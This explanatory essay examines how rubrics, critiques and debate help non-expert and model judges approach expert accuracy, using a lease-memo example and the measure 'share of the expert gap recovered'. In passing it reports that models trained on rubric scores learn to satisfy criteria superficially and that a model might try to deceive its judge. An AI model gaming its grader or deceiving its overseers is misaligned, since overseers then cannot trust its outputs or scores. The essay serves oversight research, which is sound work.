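# Measuring how far rubrics and critiques bring non-expert and model judges to expert accuracy

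## Grading work that has no answer key

Legal memos, medical advice and research plans have no answer key, and a judge (the person or model doing the grading) who lacks expertise in the subject often grades them badly. Rubrics and critiques are meant to help such a judge. A rubric splits the grading into small checks, and a critique points to a possible flaw in the work. Measuring how much they help is difficult because it requires correct grades for comparison, which are scarce for these tasks.

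Suppose a company rents a warehouse for ten years and wants to leave after five. A junior lawyer or a language model writes it a clear four-page memo saying that the lease allows the tenant to leave at year five, that the tenant must give six months' written notice, and that the last day for notice is 1 March. The memo omits a clause in a schedule at the back of the lease, under which the right to leave lapses if any repairs are outstanding on the leaving date. The warehouse roof leaks. If the company follows the memo and leaves the roof unrepaired, it will sign for new premises and still owe five more years of rent on the old ones.

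A layperson, a language model and a senior lawyer each grade the memo out of ten, with the lease in front of them. The layperson gives it 8 because it is clear, cites the lease and answers the question. The model gives it 9 and praises the structure. The senior lawyer, who has watched clients lose money on this sort of clause, turns to the schedule first and gives the memo a 2. The layperson could have read the same page, but didn't know that such clauses exist or where to look for them.

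### Why checking is usually easier than doing

Solving a sudoku can take an hour of trial and error, but checking a finished one takes only a minute or two, because the reader just confirms that every row, column and box has each digit from one to nine exactly once. Similarly, a reader can check a mathematical proof with every step written out by confirming that each line follows from earlier ones, without having to come up with the idea behind it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that producing an answer means searching a vast space of candidates, while checking means looking at one. Nobody has proved that this difference holds in general. Whether finding a solution really is harder than checking one underlies the P versus NP problem, one of the biggest open questions in computer science, as Inference's *when existence is inefficient* explains.

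A judge has a verification advantage to the extent that it can assess work more accurately, or with less effort, than it could produce work of that quality. The advantage varies a good deal between tasks. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei gives examples where it disappears or turns negative. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years. Wei also points out that preparation can increase the advantage. An answer key makes checking a competition problem trivial. A list of famous Dutch footballers makes it easier to check an answer to "name a Dutch soccer player", but checking can still take work because the list is incomplete. A rubric for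 a legal memo is like that list, in that it makes grading easier but is incomplete, so grading can still take work.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, to fuzzy, where the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may differ. Here, a fuzzy task is one whose results nobody can check against an agreed answer or by a mechanical test. Such a task can still be easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down how. The trouble comes with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is, as the paper puts it, "systematically flawed", and which tasks those are depends on who is judging. The senior lawyer can judge the lease memo fairly easily, but the layperson can easily misjudge it.

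A memo is harder to check than a sudoku solution partly because the rules of sudoku fit in a sentence, while the standard for a good memo is mostly unwritten knowledge among experienced lawyers. It is also harder because the memo's flaw is an omission. A judge can confirm in a minute that a particular clause is missing once somebody has named it, but confirming that nothing is missing means going through the whole lease with a lawyer's idea of what could go wrong, which turns checking back into search. Even a careful verdict is then only an estimate. *Rubric Curriculum RL* concludes that picking the best of several outputs this way raises expected quality but can't guarantee a correct result.

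Others expect the advantage to persist. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Leike calls it a general principle that holds across many domains, with some exceptions from cryptography, and claims that it extends to academic research. His everyday examples are sports spectators, who can tell who is winning without being able to play, and smartphone buyers, who can choose between phones without being able to build one. Neither is quite like the memo, because a match has a score and buyers are the authority on their own preferences, while the client is no authority on whether the advice is sound. His software example is closer. Finding a bug in a large code base is hard, but confirming it is much easier once somebody names the line and the input that makes it fail.

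### Rubrics, criteria, critiques and gold labels

The layperson reached the 8 by holistic grading, which means giving one overall verdict or score to the whole piece of work. Grading with written guidance, such as a page from the senior lawyer describing what a 2, a 5 and an 8 look like, is still holistic if the layperson forms a single verdict. In decomposed grading, the judge gives separate verdicts on parts or criteria, and a stated rule combines them into an overall grade.

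A rubric is the written list of criteria or score descriptions that the judge applies, and a criterion is one item of it, judged on its own. In a survey of the field, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, separate analytic rubrics, which score dimensions such as accuracy or clarity, from atomic ones, which reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no proposition. An atomic rubric for the lease memo might look like this:

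| Criterion | Points | Does the memo meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names the clause that lets the tenant leave early | 1 | Yes |
| Gives the notice period and the last date for notice | 2 | Yes |
| States every condition on the right to leave | 4 | No |
| Tells the client what to do and by when | 2 | Yes |
| Is clear to a reader without legal training | 1 | Yes |

Adding the scores gives the memo a 6. That is closer to the senior lawyer's score of 2 than the layperson's unaided 8 was, but it is still 4 points too high.

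A critique is a written claim that a piece of work has a particular flaw, given to the judge to help with grading. A critique of the memo could read: "The advice ignores the schedule, which cancels the right to leave if repairs are outstanding." The layperson can then check the schedule. People often write a rubric before they see the work, but they can only write a critique afterwards, so a critique can point out a flaw that no one foresaw. It can also be wrong, or raise a minor flaw and miss the serious one.

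Scoring the judges requires a gold label, the grade that counts as correct. The senior lawyer's grade of 2 is the obvious candidate. An experimenter could instead construct a label by deleting the paragraph on repairs from a sound memo, and would then know which version is worse without asking anyone. Constructed labels are attractive because of a problem Leike describes: a good test task should come from the real world, be too hard for people to evaluate directly, and have a known truth, but tasks with the first two properties usually lack the third.

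### The case for decomposed grading

The first premise is that narrow questions take less expertise to answer than broad ones. Judging whether a memo gives good legal advice takes a lawyer, but anyone who can read it can check whether it says that outstanding repairs cancel the right to leave. In Chen and colleagues' terms, a judge applying an atomic criterion answers "whether" rather than "how much".

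However, the premise holds only as far as the criteria are specific. The third line of the table, "States every condition on the right to leave", is barely easier to judge than the original question, because a judge who doesn't know the conditions can't tell whether the memo has them all. The version about repairs is easy to apply, but whoever wrote it had already read this lease and found the trap. The list's author now needs the expertise instead of the judge, which saves expert work if the list is used to grade hundreds of memos on the same lease, but not if it is used for only one.

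The second premise is statistical: errors on separate items partly cancel. Suppose a judge scores each criterion out of ten with a typical error (standard deviation) of two points, as often too high as too low. If the errors on 20 equally weighted criteria are unrelated, the typical error of their average is 2/√20, or about 0.45 points. If instead every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the typical error of an average over n criteria is

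2 × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n).

With ρ = 0.3 and 20 criteria, that comes to about 1.16 points, and adding more criteria cannot bring it below about 1.1. Errors can correlate this way when a layperson misunderstands the lease once and carries the misunderstanding into several answers, or when a judge impressed by fluent prose is generous on every criterion. If the generosity is the same for every memo, averaging does not remove it. Bowkis and colleagues raise a similar worry about combining research findings into an overall safety assessment, where mistakes about how the uncertainties correlate can invalidate the conclusion even when each finding is right. So this premise holds for independent errors, and data are needed to determine how independent a judge's errors are.

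The third premise is that a list stops the judge from overlooking things. The layperson didn't think about conditions on the right to leave, and a line about them in the list would have brought them up. Leike's point about bugs applies here, and it supports critiques at least as strongly as rubrics, since a critique identifies where to look.

### The case against

Quality may depend on how the parts combine. Chen and colleagues define a rubric partly by its division into independent units, but the memo's criteria are not independent. The memo earned two points for telling the client what to do and by when, but it didn't deserve them, because its advice is useless without the condition about repairs. The survey describes this problem in general terms: some criteria are prerequisites for others, and a flat weighted sum ignores that. A better rule can fix the known cases, for instance by capping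 the grade at 2 whenever the memo fails the third criterion, but whoever writes the rule has to anticipate each interaction. A second memo could mention the repairs on page three but advise the client on page one simply to send the notice. It could pass every criterion in the table and still mislead a client who stops reading after the first page.

Chen and colleagues add that yes-or-no criteria are better at separating poor work from acceptable work than at separating good work from excellent work. Two memos may both meet all five criteria even though a partner would want to sign only one of them.

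The other objection is that lists omit what their author did not foresee. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) attributes this to the verification advantage, since applying a standard to a finished piece of work is easier than writing the standard from scratch. An expert who would spot a missing clause at once on reading the memo may well fail to think of it when drawing up criteria in advance. Chen and colleagues also relay a formal result by Gupta and colleagues (2025) that for any finite, fixed set of criteria, there exists some true standard of quality with which the rubric's scores have zero correlation. This doesn't show that the standard lawyers actually use is such a case. The result counts mainly against using one list across very different tasks, and much less against a list written for this lease.

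An omission from a rubric can make a judge less accurate than having no rubric at all. Chen and colleagues argue that by defining what judges attend to, a rubric also permits them to ignore everything else. A layperson without a list might have wondered about the leaking roof, but one with five boxes to tick, none of which mentions repairs, is more likely to tick them and stop. The third premise in favour of decomposition therefore depends on the list covering nearly everything important, and the opposite can be true when it doesn't.

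### Why the answer matters

Some benchmarks now report rubric scores as their results. For HealthBench, a test of medical conversation, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 dialogues, according to Chen and colleagues. If the judge misapplies the criteria, or the criteria miss part of what makes medical advice good, the published score is wrong and its readers can't see the error. Leaving out fuzzy tasks can also make scores misleading. *benchmarking real work* (2026) argues that benchmarks such as HCAST, a suite of software tasks, contain too few of them and so might overestimate what models can do on long pieces of work. It proposes increasing the capacity to judge such tasks, either by improving automated judges or by reducing the human effort each grade takes.

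The same scores also serve as training rewards. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards outputs that get a high reward. In mathematics or programming a mechanical check can supply that reward, but for memos and medical advice developers increasingly use a rubric score. The model then learns from any grading errors, which also distort reported results. If a rubric for memos has no line on repairs, for example, a model trained on it gets no reward for mentioning them. Chen and colleagues describe models that learn to satisfy criteria superficially, and Bowkis and colleagues expect training on human approval to concentrate the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes much of the misbehaviour its author sees in current models to poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during training, though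 the author offers this as an expectation. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that human judgement enters at every stage of alignment training and has to stay reliable as AI systems move beyond what people can assess unaided.

The philosopher Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, calls it an open question how far AI assistance can make up for an evaluator's lack of expertise, and finds it hard to see such techniques enabling average crowdworkers to evaluate new research in string theory. A layperson checking a lease against a good checklist seems much more likely to succeed, and most of the work that people want graded falls somewhere between these two cases. The expert gap is the difference in accuracy between an unaided judge and an expert on the same items. The question is what share of that gap a rubric or a critique recovers (the judge's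 gain in accuracy divided by the gap), on which tasks, and at what cost. Some of the most direct evidence comes from sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model more knowledgeable than they are and experts then score the result.

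## How to calculate the share of the expert gap recovered

An experimenter needs three figures to calculate the share of the gap recovered: the judge's accuracy without help, the same judge's accuracy with help, and an expert's accuracy on the same items. Then

share recovered = (aided accuracy − unaided accuracy) / (expert accuracy − unaided accuracy).

Suppose a law firm has 200 memos that advise tenants on leaving a lease early. A senior lawyer decides whether each memo is safe to send to the client, and her verdicts are the gold labels, although such labels contain errors. A layperson without help agrees with her on 124 memos, or 62%. Applying a rubric item by item, the layperson agrees with her on 148, or 74%. A second senior lawyer agrees with her on 164, or 82%. The expert gap is therefore 20 points (82 − 62). The rubric added 12 points (74 − 62), so the layperson recovered 60% of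 the gap.

The firm needs a second lawyer because the first would agree with her own labels every time. If the firm used 100% as the ceiling instead, the same verdicts would give a share of 12/38, or 32%.

Published experiments are just as sensitive to this choice. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges two-option questions about stories that the judges could not see. Two models that had the story argued for opposite answers. Model judges scored 48% unaided and 75.6% after reading the debate, while a model judge with the full story scored 92.5%, so the debate recovered about 62% of the gap. Human judges went from 60% to 88%. The team did not test human experts, and instead used a ceiling of 89% from an earlier study of people who had the text. With that ceiling, the human judges recovered 97% of the gap. But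 the team expected 89% to be a lower bound, because it had kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited time got right. With a ceiling of 100%, the share is 70%.

Readers can also easily mistake a relative improvement for a share of the gap. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) treats expert supervision as an approximate upper bound on what a non-expert with help can achieve. Its system asks a non-expert (mostly simulated by a model) many small questions and turns the answers into a software specification. Specifications written by Gemini 2.5 Pro met 55.4% of the intended requirements with this system, compared with 35.9% after an ordinary chat. The paper reports this 19.5-point gain as a 54% improvement, which is relative to the starting score. As a share of the distance from the starting score to a perfect specification, the gain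 is 30%.

### Shares below 0 and above 1

A negative share means the help made the judge less accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy as a judge fell from 85.26% to 78.95% after it read a debate. If an expert would score 95%, the share would be −65%. The drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068), and GPT-5.2 rose from 84.85% to 90.40% in the same setting.

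A share above 1 means that the judge with help was more accurate than the expert. The advantage can be real, for instance if several lawyers pooled their knowledge in the rubric, or if the expert was tired and skipped the schedules. It can also be an artefact. If the lawyer who supplied the gold labels also wrote the rubric, a layperson who follows it will reproduce her opinions, including the mistaken ones, while the second lawyer will not. A share above 1 is therefore a reason to check whether the same person wrote the rubric and the gold labels.

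The formula gives a misleading result if the unaided judge is more accurate than the expert. Suppose the layperson scores 84% alone and 80% with the rubric, and the expert scores 82%. The change from the rubric (−4 points) and the gap to the expert (−2 points) are both negative, so the share comes out at 200% even though the rubric made the layperson less accurate.

When the gap is small, a few verdicts can change the share greatly. If the layperson scored 78% unaided and the expert 82%, the gap would be only eight memos out of 200. A rubric that led to four more correct verdicts would recover 50% of that gap, and another four more or four fewer would make the share 100% or 0%. With the original gap of 40 memos, four verdicts change the share by only 10 percentage points.

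Medical researchers have the same problem with the proportion mediated, which is the part of an effect that runs through an intermediate variable, divided by the whole effect. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* warns that this ratio can fall below zero or above one, is unstable in samples of fewer than 500 people, and can look large when the underlying effects are too small to matter. In *Estimand Alignment and Implementation Sensitivity in Causal Mediation Analysis of Environmental Mixtures*, the estimated proportion for one liver measure was 38.1%, with a 95% interval from −65.6% to 77.1%. Dividing the effect through the intermediate variable (−0.0033) by the total effect (−0.0019) gives 174% instead.

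The first of these papers suggests reporting the effect with its interval when the ratio is unreliable. The equivalent for judges is to always report the gain in points alongside the share, and to leave out the share if the data cannot rule out an expert gap of zero.

### Why this is not "performance gap recovered"

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use a formula of the same shape for something else. They first train a small model on correct labels and have it label new examples, with whatever mistakes it makes. They then train a large model on those flawed labels. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on correct labels, as a ceiling. Their measure is

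performance gap recovered = (large model trained on flawed labels − small model) / (large model trained on correct labels − small model).

Applied to the memos, this would mean training a large model on the layperson's unaided verdicts and testing whether it grades better than the layperson did. The layperson gets no help and still scores 62%, so any recovery comes from abilities the large model already had. The ceiling is also different. It is the best accuracy this model can reach with correct training labels, which may be higher or lower than a lawyer's.

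Burns and colleagues recovered about half of the gap on standard language tasks when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, but only about 10% when training models to predict which chatbot replies people prefer. They distinguish their aim from improving human supervision, but say their set-up could be used to compare the two approaches. More recently, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported that AI agents searching for better training methods recovered 0.97 of the gap on a chat preference dataset, where two of the human researchers on the team had recovered 0.23. When the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. The 0.97 does not measure how close any judge came to an expert, because it compares trained models with each other.

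### Separating decomposition from information

The layperson's 12 points have at least two possible sources. The rubric includes a fact the layperson did not know, that outstanding repairs can cancel the right to leave, and it requires a separate verdict on each criterion. The "no rubric" and "rubric applied item by item" conditions differ in both ways, so comparing them can't show that decomposed grading is better than holistic grading.

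The control is to hand over exactly the same rubric text and ask for one overall verdict. Suppose the layperson then scores 71%. Nine of the 12 points came from the information in the rubric, and only three from decomposition:

| Condition | Accuracy | Gain over unaided | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 62% | – | 0% |
| Same rubric text, one overall verdict | 71% | 9 points | 45% |
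| Rubric applied item by item | 74% | 12 points | 60% |
| Second expert | 82% | 20 points | 100% |

Even this control is imperfect if grading item by item takes longer. A layperson who spends twenty minutes on a memo instead of five, or a model judge that runs once per criterion instead of once per memo, may do better just because of the extra time or computation. A stricter control would match those too.

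In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six model judges grade answers to questions from Taiwanese national examinations, first with the full scoring guide, then with the official answer but no criteria, and finally with neither. Agreement between the judges, on a scale where 1 means that they are interchangeable, was 0.880 with the full guide and 0.888 with the official answer alone, so the criteria added almost nothing on these questions once the judges had the answer. Without the official answer, agreement fell to 0.628 and the judges' scores rose by 0.074 of full marks.

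It is unclear how far this carries over to fuzzy tasks, since a lease memo has no official answer to give the judges. No human marked the examination answers, so the experiment measured whether the judges agreed with each other and could recognise a blank sheet or a model answer, not whether they matched an expert. But it does show how someone could credit decomposition for a rubric's benefit when nearly all of that benefit came from a single piece of information.

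### How uncertain the share is

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats test items as a random sample from a much larger pool and gives the standard formulas for the resulting error. An accuracy of p on n items has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 3.4 points for the layperson unaided and 3.1 points with the rubric. If the two results are independent, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of the squares, or about 4.6 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the 12-point gain has an interval of about 3 to 21 points. Dividing by an expert gap of 20 points gives a share between about 15% and 105%. The rubric could therefore help very little or make the layperson as accurate as a second lawyer, and this range leaves out the uncertainty in the expert gap itself.

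That calculation is right if the layperson graded one set of 200 memos unaided and a different set with the rubric. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to two students who sat different years' exams, where one may have done better because the paper was easier. If both sat the same exam, the same difference in marks is stronger evidence. When the layperson grades the same memos in both conditions, differences in difficulty largely cancel, and the standard error becomes

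√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂),

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the two separate standard errors and r is the correlation between the two sets of results.

When verdicts are simply right or wrong, the sampling error depends on how many verdicts the rubric changed. Suppose it corrected 38 of the layperson's mistakes and made 14 correct verdicts wrong, for a net gain of 24. The correlation is then about 0.43, and the interval narrows to between 5 and 19 points, or 26% to 94% of the gap. If the rubric had corrected 24 mistakes and introduced none, the range would be 37% to 83%, which is still wide because 200 memos is a small sample for estimating a ratio.

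The three-point gain from decomposition is much harder to establish. If the holistic and item-by-item verdicts differ in correctness on 30 of the 200 memos, the interval runs from about −2 to 8 points. At the same rate of disagreement, an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point difference would require about 1,300 memos.

Repeated grading helps with model judges, whose verdicts on the same item vary from run to run. In Wang's example with 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference between two typical models is 11 points when each model's errors are treated separately, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging over many runs.

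People cannot forget a memo and grade it afresh. One option is to record the unaided verdict first and then provide the help, much as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* takes account of what judges believed before the debate, but a second look might improve the verdict even without help. Another option is to have different laypeople grade the same memos in each condition, which keeps the memos matched but adds differences between people.

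If the 200 memos concern only 20 leases, one misunderstanding of a lease can affect ten verdicts, so the effective sample is smaller than 200. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. The second lawyer's 82% is also an estimate from 200 memos, so it has sampling error too. A simple way to include that error is to redraw the memos at random many times, with replacement, and recalculate the whole ratio each time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses this kind of paired resampling to compare judges under different forms of help.

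### What the different measures reward

So far "accuracy" has meant the percentage of verdicts that match the gold label. By this measure, passing a flawed memo is as bad as rejecting a sound one, and a judge can score well by always giving the more common verdict. Suppose 124 of the 200 memos are sound and the unaided layperson passes all 200. The layperson is then 62% accurate without catching any flawed memos. With the rubric, the layperson rejects 38 of the 76 flawed memos and 14 of the sound ones. The second lawyer rejects 56 of the flawed memos and 16 of the sound ones.

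Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is how often the judge would match the gold labels by passing the same proportion of memos at random, so a judge who passes every memo gets 0.

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "flawed" and "sound", so the rarer verdict counts as much as the more common one. The F1 score for "flawed" is twice the number of flawed memos rejected, divided by the sum of the total number of memos rejected and the total number of flawed memos. Elasky and colleagues chose macro F1 because some forms of help push judges towards agreeing with whatever they are shown, and that alone can raise their accuracy.

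The same verdicts on the same memos give three different shares:

| Measure | Unaided | With the rubric | Second expert | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 74% | 82% | 60% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 67% |
| Macro F1 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 75% |

So an experimenter should choose the measure before seeing the results, or at least report more than one.

Scores out of ten need other measures. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's score and the gold score. Lower is better, but the recovery formula still works because both differences in it change sign. Rank correlation measures how well the judge's scores put the memos in the right order, regardless of the scores' exact values. A related measure is the proportion of pairs in which the judge prefers the better output, with ties counting as half. *JudgmentBench* (2026) uses it on legal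 tasks with outputs at known quality levels.

The two kinds of measure can disagree about who is the better judge:

| Memo | Senior lawyer | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 | 8 |

Judge A scores every memo two points too high but ranks them all correctly, so its rank correlation is 1 and its mean absolute error is 2. Judge B swaps two pairs of adjacent memos in the ranking, which lowers its rank correlation to 0.8, but its mean absolute error is only 0.8. Judge A is the better choice for picking the best of several drafts. But if the firm sends out every memo that scores 4 or more, Judge A would let all five through, including the two that the lawyer scored 2 and 3, while Judge B would stop those two.

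The intraclass correlation is, roughly, the proportion of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the pieces of work rather than differences between judges. Lin uses the version for absolute agreement, in which a consistently generous judge loses marks:

ICC(2,1) = (MS_R − MS_E) / (MS_R + (k − 1)MS_E + (k/n)(MS_C − MS_E)).

Here n is the number of answers and k is the number of judges. The mean squares MS_R and MS_C measure the variation between answers and between judges, and MS_E measures the variation left after accounting for both. Comparing each judge with the senior lawyer on the five memos gives 0.74 for Judge A and 0.93 for Judge B.

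The intraclass correlation can be low even when judges disagree little. In Lin's experiment it was only 0.466 on questions whose examiners had published no criteria, against 0.94 or more elsewhere. The judges' scores for the same answer were about as close together as on most of the other questions, but they gave all the answers nearly the same mark, so there was little real variation to detect. Kappa can also be low despite close agreement if almost every memo is sound. Both measures therefore depend on the mix of work in the sample, which makes shares based on them hard to compare between datasets.

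### Closing the gap without making checking cheap

The expert gap is the difference in accuracy between an expert judge and a non-expert or model judge on the same checking task. There is a verification advantage when checking work is more accurate or takes less effort than doing it. Help such as a rubric or critique can close the expert gap without creating a verification advantage.

Suppose a senior lawyer needs three hours to write a rubric for one lease, because she has to find every condition in it, and would need about as long to write the memo herself. A layperson who uses her rubric matches the second lawyer and recovers 100% of the gap. She spends three hours per memo if the firm uses the rubric once, less than a minute per memo if it grades 200 memos on the same lease, and 600 hours in total if the 200 memos concern 200 different leases. The share recovered would be 100% in all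 three cases, so her time has to be measured separately.

A senior lawyer may need only ten minutes to check a memo that takes three hours to write, but this large verification advantage doesn't help a layperson judge the memo.

Elasky and colleagues had one model propose solutions to programming and logic puzzles, a second criticise or endorse them, and a weaker model judge whether they were correct. The critic's advantage over the judge at checking solutions predicted whether its help would work, but the gap between the critic's own ability to check solutions and to produce them did not. They tested only five pairings of models and offer this as a hypothesis, but it makes sense, because a critic is of little use to a judge who can check solutions just as well.

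When a rubric closes the gap, the expertise often comes from whoever wrote it. In *RubricBench* (2026), DeepSeek-v3.2's score as a judge rose from 38.8% to 57.8% when it wrote its own rubrics, and across the models tested, human-written rubrics added about another 26%. Lin's official answers are an extreme case, since the examiners had already worked out the solutions. When Lin removed them, the judges could still separate good answers from bad on a mathematics question they could solve themselves, but on questions they could only check against the official answer, the spread between the scores shrank to about a third of its original size.

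## What can serve as the correct grade

Every accuracy in the recovery formula is a rate of agreement with gold labels, so the result depends on where the labels come from. The law firm used one senior lawyer's verdicts. It could also have asked several lawyers, deliberately added flaws to sound memos, chosen questions with known answers and hidden those answers from the judge, or waited to see which tenants got out of their leases. Each of these methods can fail in a different way.

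### Asking several experts

If three lawyers each grade 90% of memos correctly and their errors are independent, their majority verdict is correct about 97% of the time. A majority doesn't correct errors that all three make, for example because they trained at the same firm and none of them reads the schedules. Experts are also expensive, so many datasets have only two per item, which leaves no majority when they disagree.

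In HealthBench, a medical benchmark, physicians judged whether model responses met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts on 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Since 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders, most disagreements were between just two physicians.

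The analysis attributes 2.4% of the variance in the "met" or "not met" verdicts to differences between physicians, which means few physicians are consistently much stricter than the rest. Another 15.8% comes from differences between criteria, because responses meet some criteria more often than others. Neither factor explains the remaining 81.8%.

These percentages are shares of all the variation in the verdicts, not just of the disagreement between physicians. The statistical model has no separate term for the individual response, so the 81.8% includes differences between good and bad responses that both physicians recognized. The published figures allow a rough estimate of that part. Two physicians differ on the same case about 22% of the time, which implies a variance within cases of about 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. So roughly 60% of the variation comes from physicians judging the same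 case differently, and about 23 of the 81.8 points come from real differences between responses. When Borgohain and Mariathas modelled disagreement directly, the choice of criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of it.

Physicians disagreed more often when information was missing or unclear, but uncertainty in the medicine itself made no detectable difference. In a separate group process, physicians had tagged some of the prompts by type of uncertainty. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, 13.4% where only the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Compared with cases with no uncertainty, the odds of disagreement (disagreements divided by agreements) were 2.55 times as high when information was missing or unclear, and 1.01 times as high when only the medicine was uncertain.

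For the law firm, this suggests giving its experts the whole lease and the client's circumstances before asking for a verdict. That might not help much, since the tags explained only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may come from physicians being inconsistent with themselves, but no physician graded the same case twice, so we can't tell from the data how much. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who saw the same atypical sample again repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time.

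The HealthBench physicians at least shared a criterion. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from business-school cases. To check its automated grading, three annotators each wrote a rubric independently and used it to grade the same ten model responses. Although all three had the instructor's solution, their scores for one response ranged from 0% to 100%. Across the ten responses, 46.7% of the pairs of scores were within ten points of each other. Ten responses is a small sample, but averaging scores as far apart as 0% and 100% would give a gold label that depends more on the choice of annotators than on the response.

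### Who counts as an expert

Replacing experts with cheaper annotators can produce worse labels, even if it produces many more of them. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 200 text conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another offers support. Experts, crowd workers and language models answered 21 questions about the quality of the support. The team measured agreement with weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for ordered scales that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

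The median across the questions was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.33 between crowd workers and experts. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd workers, but the median of the individual results it lists is 0.33.) Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions, and averaging over more crowd workers doesn't remove a bias that most of them share. If the crowd workers' ratings were used as the correct grades, the experts would look like poor judges.

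Gemini 2.5 Pro's median agreement with the experts was 0.60, slightly above the experts' agreement with each other. This comparison favours the model because its figure measures agreement with the median of the three experts' ratings, which is steadier than any one expert's, while the experts' figure measures agreement between individual experts.

Expert agreement also varied widely by question. It was 0.76 on whether a reply explores the person's feelings and 0.29 on whether it communicates an understanding of those feelings. Low agreement limits how accurate any judge can appear, so a judge that reaches 0.3 on the second question may be doing as well as an expert, but 0.3 on the first would be poor. Pooling all the questions would hide the difference between these two cases.

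### Damaging good work and planting flaws

Constructed labels, like JudgmentBench's known quality levels, avoid the disagreement. But if the firm deletes the paragraph on repairs from a sound memo, it knows only that the original is better, not whether the damaged version deserves a 2 or a 6. And if the original has a flaw that nobody noticed, a judge who correctly rejects both versions is marked wrong on the original.

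Damaging a memo can also leave traces that make it easy to reject without knowing any law, such as a jump from paragraph 6 to paragraph 8, or a reference to "the repairs described below" when none are described. A layperson who learned to look for gaps in the numbering would score well in the experiment but do no better on real memos.

The label for a planted flaw, or for a natural one that an expert has annotated, records what is wrong and where, so the experimenter can also check whether a judge rejected the memo for the right reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets of long solutions with such labels. They cover medicine, mathematics, science and programming, plus a collection on surgery, US law and the constructed language Lojban. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or identified its errors. The errors in the medical set are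 mistakes that models actually made, while experts wrote the flawed science solutions and a model produced the flawed mathematics.

Recchia and colleagues scored judges on whether they could tell correct solutions from flawed ones and, separately, name the flaw. On the medical set, the best model had an F1 score of 0.937 for telling them apart and named the flaw in 80.4% of the flawed solutions. A single clinician had an F1 score of 0.548 and named the flaw in 34.4%. The gold labels came from several clinicians, so one clinician's score may be too low to serve as the ceiling. An experimenter who used that clinician as the expert in the recovery formula would find that an unaided model judge already scored far above the expert.

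Even when a flaw is planted, judges can disagree about what it is. For the science questions, the team gave OpenAI's o3 model both the correct and the flawed solution and asked it to describe the first error. Its answer matched the expert author's in 78.5% of cases. Agreement was much lower for arguments that reached the right verdict about a computer program for a wrong reason. Human annotators matched the reference description of the error 26.4% of the time, and the best model matched it 40.1% of the time. Some of these mismatches may be scoring mistakes, because the team used a Claude model to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same error.

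The team also warns that its errors may differ from those of a model trying to deceive its judge. The lease memo has a milder version of this problem. A firm that plants wrong dates and missing clauses will learn how well a judge catches those errors, but the memos it receives may have other kinds.

### Hiding an answer or waiting for one

Another approach is to use a task with a checkable answer and hide it from the judge. Khan and colleagues did this with questions about a story that the judges could not read. The labels are then close to certain, but the task is no longer fuzzy in the relevant sense. Their judges were missing the story itself, whereas the layperson with the lease can read the lease but lacks the knowledge to interpret it. The firm could hide the answer to "What is the last day for notice?" and measure how well a rubric helps people find it, but the result may not carry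 over to judging whether the advice as a whole is sound. A correct final answer can also rest on bad reasoning, as the arguments about programs show.

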